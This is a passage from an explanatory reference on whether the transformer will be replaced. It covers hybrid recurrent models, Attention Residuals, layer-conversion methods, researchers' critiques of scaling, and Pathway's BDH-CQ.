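But companies will change a design for much less than a 77-fold gain. Many developers adopted mixtures of experts, which roughly double efficiency, according to an earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. For a company that spends a billion dollars on training, a reliable 20% saving would pay for a lot of engineering. A design that replaces some layers and keeps the rest needs a much smaller improvement than one that makes developers start over.

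A new architecture can even succeed without using training compute more efficiently than the transformer. Training compute doesn't count the memory a model needs when it answers questions, which recurrent layers are supposed to reduce. If a hybrid only matches a transformer's loss for the same training compute but costs half as much to run on long documents, it shows no efficiency gain on this measure, but companies would still want it.

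### Chips, software and skills

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She worried that specialised chips make it ever more expensive to work on ideas that don't suit them.

The transformer was certainly lucky to suit the available hardware. Graphics processors are fast when they can do many multiplications at once, and attention, unlike an LSTM, lets them do so throughout training. But this luck can't fully explain the transformer's success. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, not hours, so running in parallel gave the transformer no advantage in their comparison, and it still came out well ahead.

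Since then, the industry has built more of its software and expertise around the transformer. Engineers have written highly tuned attention kernels, short programs that each carry out a single operation on a chip. FlashAttention, the best known, makes attention faster without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Serving software, which handles requests from millions of users, depends on the KV cache. If two users send prompts with the same first thousand tokens, the software can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both. It can reuse a recurrent layer's work this way only if it saved a copy of the state at the last shared token, because it can't recover an earlier state by deleting entries from a later one. A team that has trained five transformers also knows what a failing run looks like and which settings to change, and some of that knowledge would be useless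 for another design.

This kind of lock-in is a much weaker barrier to a hybrid than to a wholly new architecture. A developer who swaps softmax attention for linear attention in some of the layers can keep the tokens, the embeddings, the feed-forward blocks and most of the tools for spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

The new layers also suit the old chips better than an LSTM does. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a running total, so a program can divide the text into chunks and handle a whole chunk at once. If S is the state at the start of a chunk, and Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of its tokens, then the outputs O and the new state S′ are

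$$O=QS+(QK^{\top}\odot M)V,\qquad S'=S+K^{\top}V$$

Here M is a table of ones and zeros that hides later tokens, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term accounts for everything before the chunk, and the second is ordinary attention within the chunk, without the softmax. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do best. An LSTM can't use this shortcut because it passes its state through a nonlinear function at every token, so the state isn't a simple sum of each token's contribution.

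Other departures need even less new infrastructure. A looped transformer can use existing attention kernels, calling them more often. A text diffusion model can use the same layers with a different mask, but it needs new serving software because it doesn't produce tokens in order.

Writing new kernels is also getting easier, because language models can now do it. The task suits them unusually well because a program can check a kernel's output against a slow but correct version, time the kernel, and send it back to the model for another attempt. An unfamiliar design once had to wait for one of a few specialists to take an interest. Models can improve attention kernels in the same way, but after years of expert work those presumably have less room for improvement, so the gap between them and kernels for new designs should narrow.

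Unlike software, chips can't be rewritten once a company has bought them. The extreme case would be a chip that runs only transformers, with the pattern of softmax attention and feed-forward blocks built into its circuits. It could be faster and cheaper than a graphics processor at that job. It would also run a looped transformer well if it could send a token back through the same layers, but it might be useless for most of the layers in Kimi K3. A laboratory that filled its data centres with such chips would have a strong reason to keep softmax attention for as long as the chips lasted, whereas one with general-purpose processors could drop it in the next training run.

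## The case that it is replaced part by part

On the part-by-part view, developers can leave the transformer without ever deciding to, and no single model will mark its end. A team can change the position encoding in one model and some of the attention layers in the next, keep whatever works, and never risk a full training run on a wholly new design. Developers have already replaced many parts. In 2026 the replacements grew to include most of the attention layers in some leading open models, and the rule by which layers add up their outputs.

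### What developers have changed since 2017

The table below lists the main changes. Many of its entries come from Tan and colleagues, whose survey lists 59 model releases from October 2022 to 22 September 2026. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, covers the most recent changes, including those in K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November.

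| Part | Design in 2017 | Later changes | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A vector added to each embedding | Rotating the queries and keys (RoPE, 2021); none at all in Kimi K3 (2026) | The matching of queries with keys |
| Normalisation | After each block | Before each block (GPT-2, 2019); a simpler formula (RMSNorm, 2019) | Rescaling vectors to a standard size |
| Keys and values | A separate set for each head | One set for all heads (2019); one per group of heads (2023); a compressed vector (DeepSeek-V2, 2024) | An entry for every past token |
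| Feed-forward block | One block for all tokens | Many parallel experts, with a few active per token (Mixtral, 2023) | Separate processing of each token |
| Sliding windows | Every layer sees the whole text | Most layers see only recent tokens (Gemma 3, 2025) | Softmax attention, and some layers with the full view |
| Sparse attention | Each token reads all earlier ones | Each token reads a selection (DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025) | Access to individual past tokens |
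| Recurrent layers | None | Most layers in Jamba (2024), MiniMax-01 (2025) and Kimi K3 (2026) | Some attention layers, and the feed-forward blocks |
| Residual connections | A sum with equal weights | Several parallel streams (DeepSeek V4, 2026); a weighted choice (Kimi K3, 2026) | Access to the output of earlier layers |

Engineers can swap attention layers for recurrent layers without redesigning the rest of the model, because both take in one vector per token and output one of the same width.

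Developers can greatly shrink the cache of keys and values and still let the model look up any earlier token. An attention layer with 128 heads, each with 128 numbers per key and per value, has to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token of text. If each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values, this falls to 2,048. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector. At the settings used in the OneRec Team's *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), that vector takes only 576 numbers, or 1.8% of the original. The cache still grows with the text under both methods.

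Some changes also make others possible. Kimi K3 can do without position encoding because its recurrent layers already track word order. Raschka believes it is the first frontier-level model with no position encoding in any layer. A developer who had tried removing position encoding from a plain transformer might well have rejected the change.

Developers sometimes change their minds. MiniMax went from hybrids back to full attention, then to a model with 3 full-attention layers and 57 sparse ones. K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from September 2026, uses full attention throughout, and its main saving comes from sharing keys and values.

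Tan and colleagues count 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024–2025 and none of 6 before that. But they call any mixture of two kinds of layer a hybrid, including sliding-window with full attention, and only 9 of the 27 have recurrent layers, up from 6 of the 25 in 2024–2025. Six of those nine are Qwen models from Alibaba, where Tan and colleagues work. Because each Qwen release is counted separately, the total reflects how often Alibaba releases models more than how many companies have adopted recurrence.

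Their comparison of 11 leading open models is stronger evidence. Five of the models use recurrent layers, and all 11 keep some way of retrieving individual tokens. So far, developers have reduced attention, often drastically, but have not removed it.

### What the leading developers have disclosed

Tan and colleagues compiled their inventory mainly from official papers, technical reports, model cards and configuration files. The next table combines it with Raschka's notes on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Glimmer. The last column lists model families missing from the inventory.

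| Developer | Documented model | How it mixes tokens | Not in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear-attention layers, 24 sparse-attention layers | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer | |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Sliding windows and compressed sparse attention | |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Mamba layers with some full attention | |
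| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | Full attention in every layer | |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Four or five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer | Gemini |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Local and global attention | Other Muse models |
| OpenAI | None | Reportedly a loop in GPT-6 Astra, with no official design in the inventory | GPT |
| Anthropic | None | No official design in the inventory | Claude |
| xAI | None | No official design in the inventory | Grok |

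The inventory is a selection, so a company with no entry may have mentioned details of its design elsewhere. But the gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the survey. Google's entry is for Gemma, its family of open models, and Gemini may or may not share that design.

The evidence for gradual replacement comes almost entirely from companies that release their weights. Outsiders can count the recurrent layers in a Qwen model because Alibaba publishes the configuration file. If Claude and Gemini turned out to be fairly ordinary transformers, the list of changes would still be accurate but would describe only part of the frontier.

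### Attention Residuals

The residual connection survived longer than most of the original parts. It is what produces the residual stream. If $v_0$ is a token's embedding and $v_i$ is the output of sublayer i (counting each attention operation and each feed-forward block separately), the input to sublayer l is

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}v_i$$

A standard transformer adds each sublayer's output to a running total with a weight of 1. *Attention Residuals* (2026), from Moonshot's Kimi Team, points out that this total grows with depth, so each output makes up a smaller and smaller share of it. Later sublayers have to learn larger outputs to have any influence. They also see only the total, so they can't pick out the output of a particular early sublayer.

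Attention Residuals replaces the fixed weights with learned ones:

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to l}=\frac{\exp\left(w_l\cdot\text{norm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(w_l\cdot\text{norm}(v_j)\right)}$$

Each sublayer uses one learned vector, $w_l$, as its query. The model rescales every earlier output to a standard size, so that an output can't get more weight just by being large. It then takes the dot product of each with $w_l$ and applies softmax to the scores to get the weights. An output that scores 2 points more than another gets about 7.4 times its weight. The query is the same for every token, but the weights can differ between tokens because the outputs do. Training starts with every $w_l$ at zero, which gives all the outputs equal weight.

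Keeping every earlier output available adds a lot of overhead in a large model spread over many chips. A lighter version sums outputs in the usual way within groups of neighbouring sublayers, then applies the softmax to the group totals. In a test model with 54 sublayers, the softmax covered only nine totals and the embedding. The Kimi Team measured its overhead at less than 4% in training and less than 2% in typical use.

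The reported 1.25-fold gain in compute comes from much smaller models than Kimi K3. The team trained five sizes, the largest with 528 million active parameters, and fitted a curve to the loss of each design:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=1.891\,C^{-0.057},\qquad L_{\text{grouped}}=1.870\,C^{-0.058}$$

C is training compute in PFLOP/s-days, where one PFLOP/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 5.6 PFLOP/s-days, the curves give losses of 1.714 and 1.692, a difference of 1.3%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, the ordinary design would need $(1.714/1.692)^{1/0.057}\approx 1.25$ times as much compute to close the gap. The two exponents are almost equal, so the advantage should stay roughly constant as models grow. In this respect, the change resembles the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, not the switch from LSTM to transformer.

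The Kimi Team also trained two 48-billion-parameter models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary addition and one with Attention Residuals. The model with Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Most of the gains were smaller than 2 points, but it gained 7.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Kimi Linear, the released model with the same basic design, still used ordinary addition, according to Raschka's explainer, also called *Attention Residuals*. Moonshot therefore had a working hybrid, tested the new rule on separate copies of the design, and then used both the hybrid design and the new rule in K3. We would expect this sequence if companies were replacing the transformer part by part.

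The independent evidence is mixed. Attention Residuals, or AttnRes, lost 6 points in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model released in November, describes using the grouped version with eight sublayers per group. A developer training a model of that size would be unlikely to have kept a change that lost 6 points, so it is less likely that the method works only in Moonshot's code.

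Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, 2026). The company credited Attention Residuals, linear attention, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data. If the 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals held at K3's size, which nobody outside Moonshot can check, it would account for about a quarter of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Four gains of that size would multiply to about 2.4. None of them alone would justify abandoning the transformer, but together they would give a company a serious advantage.

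K3 replaced most of its attention along the text with recurrence, but it also added attention across its layers, in place of a simple running total that the Kimi Team likens to a recurrent network. This second change puts K3 at level 3 of this reference's scale as well as level 2.

### Turning a trained transformer into a hybrid

Changing a part normally means training a new model from scratch. In *Priming* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon Web Services avoid most of that training. They take a trained transformer, replace some of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and train the result for a relatively short time.

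The difficulty is that some attention layers are much harder to replace than others. For a text of T tokens, write the weights of one attention head as a T × T table M, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share that token i takes from token j. If we cut the text after token k, everything that later tokens take from earlier ones lies in rows k+1 to T and columns 1 to k. A recurrent layer has to pass all of this through its state. To reproduce the table exactly, the state needs at least this many dimensions:

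$$n_{\min}=\max_{k}\ \text{rank}\left(M_{k+1:T,\,1:k}\right)$$

The rank is low if later tokens all draw on the same few combinations of earlier ones. If each later token looks up something different, the rank can grow with the length of the text, and a small state is then not enough. Even when the rank is low, the theorem guarantees a suitable recurrence only for one given text, while a real layer needs a single set of weights that works for every text.

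Calculating these ranks for every layer and text is impractical, so the team uses a cheaper test. The whole conversion has four steps:

1. Replace one attention layer at a time with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and measure how much the model's scores on long-document tasks fall. The layers that matter least will become recurrent.
2. Copy the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs from each of those attention layers into its replacement. Copy the embeddings, feed-forward blocks and remaining attention layers unchanged.
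3. Train the new layers to reproduce the original model's internal vectors on ordinary web text.
4. Train the whole hybrid to predict the next token, using data for the tasks it will have to do.

In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the most important attention layers were in the middle and later parts of the network, but in no regular pattern. Choosing attention layers by importance gave 30% better results on long documents than spacing them evenly.

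The conversion takes much less training than the original model did. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its converted versions needed fewer than 150 billion more, or about 0.4% as many. The converted Qwen3-32B scored 3.8 points higher on reasoning benchmarks than the original, but the conversion included extra training. When the unconverted transformer received the same post-training, the hybrid's scores were within about 1% of its scores, so the gain isn't evidence that hybrids reason better. With half as many attention layers, the hybrid needed about half the memory for its context and produced text up to 2.3 times as fast on long inputs.

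A cautious company risks little by trying a conversion, because a failed one wastes less than 0.5% of the tokens and the company still has its original transformer. But conversion can only reduce the cost of running the model, since the company has already paid to train it.

It is less clear how far this extends. Kimi K3 is about 90 times the size of a 32-billion-parameter model, and it has recurrence in three-quarters of its layers, while the hybrid has it in half. The choice of layers also depends on the tests in step 1, so the hybrid might be worse at something those tests didn't cover.

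Conversions can also follow one another. In the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report*, the OneRec Team started with models that already combined full attention with layers that store summaries of distant text. The team further compressed the summaries and made the full-attention layers sparse, without training a new model from scratch. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the smaller model's cache shrank by another 40%. Retrieval held up well, but the model got worse at tasks that require taking in the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words.

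### When small changes add up to a break

Gradual change should help people who study the internals of models. If only one part changes at a time, a researcher can test an existing method on the new version, see what fails, and fix it before the next change. Conversion makes this especially easy because the original transformer and the hybrid start with the same embeddings and feed-forward weights, and step 3 trains the hybrid to produce similar internal vectors. A probe that works on one might therefore work on the other with little or no retraining, though the final round of training could make their internal vectors less similar. This would be simple to check, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues have released their converted models and the Qwen3 weights are public.

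But gradual change inside a company may not look gradual from outside. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used softmax attention in every layer. A year later, its successor used recurrent layers for three-quarters of them, had no position encoding, and combined the outputs of its layers by a new rule instead of keeping a single running total for each token. Moonshot's engineers had tried these parts in smaller models first, but a researcher who worked only on the main Kimi models got them all at once. If a probe then failed, it would be hard to know which change had caused the failure.

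The changes also come quickly. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, 100 days later. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro replaced all 24 remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. A careful study of those 24 layers begun in July would have been describing a superseded model by November. The 69 linear-attention layers stayed, so work on them would have kept its value for longer, but nobody could have known in July which layers to study.

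A series of small changes can make detailed knowledge of particular parts obsolete if researchers can't keep up, even if no single change would. A list of components isn't enough to tell whether they can keep up. For closed models, only the companies' staff and outsiders given access can follow the changes.

Another weakness of the part-by-part view as a forecast is that a company that changes one part at a time will keep only the changes that help immediately or soon afterwards. It may never find a design whose parts are useful only in combination. It could also spend years making its models cheaper to run without building one that learns on the job, which transformative AI requires if the transformer's critics are right.

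## The case that transformative AI needs a different architecture

Several prominent researchers think today's language models will fall short of transformative AI however large they get, and some have left frontier companies to build something else. They disagree about what is wrong. Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer who now works at Sakana AI, blames the architecture. Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever mainly blame how developers train the models. Steven Byrnes and Jerry Tworek think the problem is that a model stops learning once people start using it. Only Jones's objection is a direct argument for leaving the transformer. Developers could change the training objective, or let the weights keep changing in use, and still have attention in every layer.

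### Jones and the local minimum

Jones worries about research that changes one part at a time. In the podcast interview *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025), he recalled the years when recurrent networks led the field and he eagerly read each new paper on predicting text one character at a time. Researchers would move a gate or change the starting weights, and the score would improve from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next character (lower is better). Then his team tried a very deep transformer and got about 1.1, and colleagues politely suggested that he had mixed up his units.

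Years of good work on recurrent networks had suddenly become redundant. Jones suspects the same will happen to today's papers on where to put the normalisation layer. He fears the field is stuck in a "local minimum", where every small change makes things worse even though something much better lies further off.

Jones grants that with enough patience, data and computing power, people can make current networks do almost anything, but he objects to how the networks do it. In one of his favourite examples, several networks learn to separate two interlocking spirals of points. The ordinary networks classify every point correctly, but they draw the boundary as a patchwork of small pieces, while a less common design draws a spiral. Only the spiral has much chance of continuing correctly beyond the data. Jones thinks a similar fault explains why a language model can solve a PhD-level problem and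 then make an absurd mistake in the next sentence.

But the ordinary networks in this example contain no attention, and they use the same kind of layer as the transformer's feed-forward block. Hybrids, looped transformers and text diffusion models all keep that block, so if Jones is right about the spirals, most alternatives to the transformer have the same flaw.

His company's alternative is the Continuous Thought Machine. Sakana AI's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines* describes a network that works through a problem step by step, using the timing of its neurons' activity, especially how they synchronise. It can take more steps on harder problems. It is still a research model and a long way from a frontier language model.

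Jones's history shows that a large jump can come while experts are refining the current design, but not that transformative AI needs another jump. In a TED talk quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones*, Jones himself said that research on the current technology would "bring a lot of value in the coming years".

Speaking to students in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. A reader of Marcus pointed out that Altman had been asked which undervalued field might suddenly take off, and had added that models are now clever enough to help with the search. In that context, Altman was describing a research opportunity.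 If the new architecture matched the 77-fold saving in compute that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer in 2017, transformative AI might come sooner, but the transformer might still have reached it alone.

### Blaming the training

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put it more bluntly before leaving the company: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The publication Transformer quotes the remark in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He wants a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next and what its own actions would change. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on one.

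His objection to language models is that they learn by predicting raw data, one token after another. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. In his alternative, JEPA, the network predicts a compressed description of the missing part instead. If x is the visible part of a video and y is the hidden part, training reduces roughly

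$$\left\lVert P(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\right\rVert$$

E is an encoder, which turns video into vectors, P is a predictor, and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder can leave out the leaves because training doesn't reward it for redrawing them. According to Transformer, a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version from Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers. LeCun's argument is therefore mostly against language models trained to predict text, rather than against attention. Manifold's graded question lists JEPA as a new paradigm that would displace the transformer, but a future JEPA system could use attention throughout.

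Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He considers this the most fundamental problem, and he too is looking for something other than a new kind of layer. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every problem they can find and generate more.

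Sutskever also discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model trained by simple reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback. But he said a value function only makes learning faster, and developers could get the same results without one. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. According to Calcalist, he thinks the answer is a basic principle of machine learning that nobody has found.

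Such a principle might need a new architecture, or it might be a better way to train the existing one. Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond text prediction. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel before her driving test, while Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, her 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, so Waymo has driven more than 100,000 times as far. The gap is very large, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo. She had already spent years learning to see and move, and people expect a robot taxi to be safer than a teenager.

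### Learning that stops at release

Sutskever has also pointed out that a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on "continual learning" (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, which Byrnes and Tworek both treat as the central problem.

Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people who learn will not produce a model that learns as they do. A model trained on everything a student writes during a year of physics could learn to write like a beginner or like someone at the end of the course. But the student's brain changed during the year, while the model's weights won't change when it is given a new subject, so any new understanding has to fit into its prompt and activations.

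Readers debated this argument in the comments on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten. One objected that developers now also train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not only by imitation. Another replied that this doesn't help if the weights are frozen afterwards, and quoted Byrnes as saying he doesn't believe later training can turn a language model into a real continual learner. Nobody in the exchange could explain why later training shouldn't be able to do this.

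One of the sceptical readers suspected that the obstacle is partly commercial. If a model learned on the job, each customer would end up with a different version and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. That is a serious drawback for a company that replaces its models every few months. Another reader noted that an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee learns from five or ten.

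Tworek helped create the approach he now finds inadequate. He worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He then founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. The company is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on architectures meant to scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

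机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with both founders, gives Tworek's reasons. In 2024 he thought that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece and that AGI might come in 2025. Models improved, but he saw that gains in the laboratory didn't fully carry over to vague and changing problems outside it. When a model fails at something new, people collect examples and retrain it, so in his view the model is only the product of the laboratory's learning.

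Tworek considers both existing ways of adapting a released model inadequate. A user can put new information in the prompt, which is quick and leaves the old skills intact, but the prompt has limited room and the information is lost when the session ends or the software compresses it. A developer can instead keep adjusting the weights, which lasts longer but takes a lot of data and can destroy earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants a third way, called meta-learning, in which training also produces the rule the model will later use to learn.

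None of this rules out attention. According to 机器之心, the founders think the next architecture need not abandon the transformer completely. A model that learned safely from each day's work would reach level 5 on this reference's scale even if it kept all its attention layers. Anil separately objects to the fixed number of layers, a problem that looping the layers might fix.

### Memory that changes in use

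Some designs already do a modest form of what Tworek wants. In the simplest linear attention, the state S is a running total of keys multiplied by values. Test-time training treats S as the weights of a very small model whose job is to return the right value for each key. When a new token arrives with key k and value v, the layer measures the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert kS-v\rVert^2$ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce it:

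$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\eta\,k_t^{\top}\left(v_t-k_tS_{t-1}\right)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a document gives the time of a meeting as 3 o'clock and later corrects it to 5, and both statements produce the same key, of length 1. Simple linear attention adds the two values and returns 8. With η = 1, the update above first stores 3, then computes an error of 2 and changes the stored value to 5.

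This update, known as the delta rule, is already in commercial use. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for each layer of full attention, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Gated DeltaNet is the delta rule with a factor that lets old information fade. So in a narrow sense, part of Qwen3-Next learns while it processes its input.

More ambitious versions have stayed much smaller. The largest model in the 2024 paper that introduced test-time training layers had 1.3 billion parameters. A version from late 2025, which reached 3 billion, keeps attention over a sliding window and retrains some of its own feed-forward weights on the text it is processing. Another group used the idea in a video model with 14 billion parameters. Titans, from Google, replaces the matrix S with a small neural network and changes it most when the input is surprising, meaning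 the error produces a large gradient. Its largest published language model had 760 million parameters. Nested learning, also from Google, gives a model several memories that update at different speeds, so some hold recent details and others change slowly. Its test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Kimi K3 is roughly a thousand times the size of the 3-billion-parameter model. The small designs might scale well, but nobody has publicly shown that they do. In most of these experiments, the new memory also lasts for only one text. Keeping it for months would mean deciding what to store permanently and what to discard, and catastrophic forgetting then becomes a problem.

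### Dragon Hatchling and BDH-CQ

Pathway has gone further than most in building a complete alternative to the transformer, which it is selling. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience" and that writing out a chain of thought is a poor way to reason.

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe the company's first design, BDH, as a network of artificial neurons whose connections change as it reads. One set of connections stays fixed after training. A second set, σ, starts afresh and follows the rule that neuroscientists sum up as "neurons that fire together wire together". If neuron i is active and neuron j fires next, the link between them gets stronger:

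$$\sigma(i,j)\leftarrow\sigma(i,j)+Y(i)\,X(j)$$

Here Y(i) and X(j) measure how active the two neurons are. When neuron i is active again, it passes activity to neuron j in proportion to σ(i, j). If the neurons stand for facts, the network has stored the link from one fact to the other and will make the same inference more readily next time.

Storing a link for every pair of neurons would take too much memory, so the version of BDH that Pathway trains stores a short vector at each neuron instead. The number of parameters is about 3 × 256 × the number of neurons, so a one-billion-parameter model has about 1.3 million neurons. Only about 5% of the neurons fire in one of the main vectors. Kosowski and colleagues found that, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, BDH performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer of the same size trained on the same data. GPT-2 dates from 2019,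 so this is a respectable start for a new design but a long way from the frontier.

The rule for σ adds the product of two activities to a running total, as linear attention does. Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge that the trainable version relies on linear attention. Manifold's first-AGI question counts linear attention as attention, so the best-known "post-transformer" design might well qualify as a transformer under that question. By the memory criterion, the design belongs with Mamba, because it has no softmax attention and its state has a fixed size.

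Its successor, BDH-CQ, came out in August 2026. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model works in two stages:

$$S_t=U_\theta(S_{t-1},D_t),\qquad H_{r+1}=F_\theta(H_r,S_K)$$

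In the first stage, it reads the K examples one at a time and updates the memory S with each example $D_t$. In the second, it turns the new grid into a workspace H and revises H several times using the finished memory. It then outputs the answer without writing any reasoning as text. The exact update rules are secret.

With 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles, or 29.5%, in at most two attempts each. It took 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an Nvidia H200, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, about 57 times the cost of BDH-CQ. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the ratio fell to 11.

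There are good reasons to discount the ratio. Engdahl and colleagues compare the cost of Pathway's hardware time with the price OpenAI charges customers. They also give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run at the standard setting with the same score, which would make Luna only about three times as expensive as BDH-CQ. Luna is also a general language model, whereas Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind. The score is better supported. Co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced it without access to the weights, and Łukasz Kaiser told Live Science, in *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, that he had replicated the ARC-AGI-1 results himself.

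Leading models score far higher on the test. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, though it used vastly more computation. The best models of 2026 solve nearly all the puzzles.

BDH-CQ doesn't learn after deployment in Tworek's sense either. Its weights stay fixed, and it learns each rule from the examples it is given, as an ordinary transformer does with examples in a prompt. Two earlier small models, HRM and TRM, did adjust their weights to the examples for each new puzzle. Engdahl and colleagues cite costs of $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

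Engdahl and colleagues tested BDH-CQ on generalisation, which Sutskever considers a weakness of current models. They gave it examples of sorting two to four coloured bars by height, then tested it on longer rows. It did well with five bars, but got only 29 of 36 rows right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate test on eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. A person who understood sorting wouldn't need that example. So a model with a different kind of memory and no written reasoning still showed the same weakness, which is weak evidence that the training is at fault.

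Pathway plans to build a full language model and scale the design to 600 billion parameters. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments up to that size in which loss fell much as it does for transformers. If those results hold up, BDH will deserve much more attention than it would for a low-cost result on an old test.

### Have transformers stalled?

OpenAI's Orion gave some support to critics who had predicted that making models bigger would soon bring smaller gains. According to Dubach, the model, trained in a very large run, reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training and improved little after that. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5.

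But progress continued, because developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Predictions of a general stall in 2025 or 2026 have held up poorly. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We don't see a wall". The Transformer article, though sympathetic to the critics, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and accepts that language models may reach AGI before the alternatives are ready.

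Some optimistic predictions failed too. Tworek, for example, predicted that AGI might arrive in 2025. Marcus says he always held that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". That is correct so far, but it doesn't show that further scaling will fail.

The record is also weaker evidence about the transformer than about large language models. Given what is known about Kimi K3 and reported about GPT-6 Astra, some of the progress in 2026 may have come from moving away from the 2017 transformer design.

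The critics' best reply is that test scores measure the wrong thing. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want to do well on. He described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when he complained about the second. Tworek calls training tasks and tests two sides of the same coin. On this account, a model can improve on every published benchmark and still fail at a job it wasn't trained for.

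How much this matters depends on which jobs have to be automated. A company that retrains its models every few months can teach them whatever earlier versions got wrong, and that may be enough if the first automated AI researcher needs only skills that many researchers already have. The critics' case is stronger for work where people learn most of what they need on the job, such as a year-long experiment no one has tried before. A fair test would be to give a capable new employee and a frozen model with good notes the same unfamiliar job for three months, and see which is still improving at the end.

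## Does the cost of attention push recurrence into frontier models?

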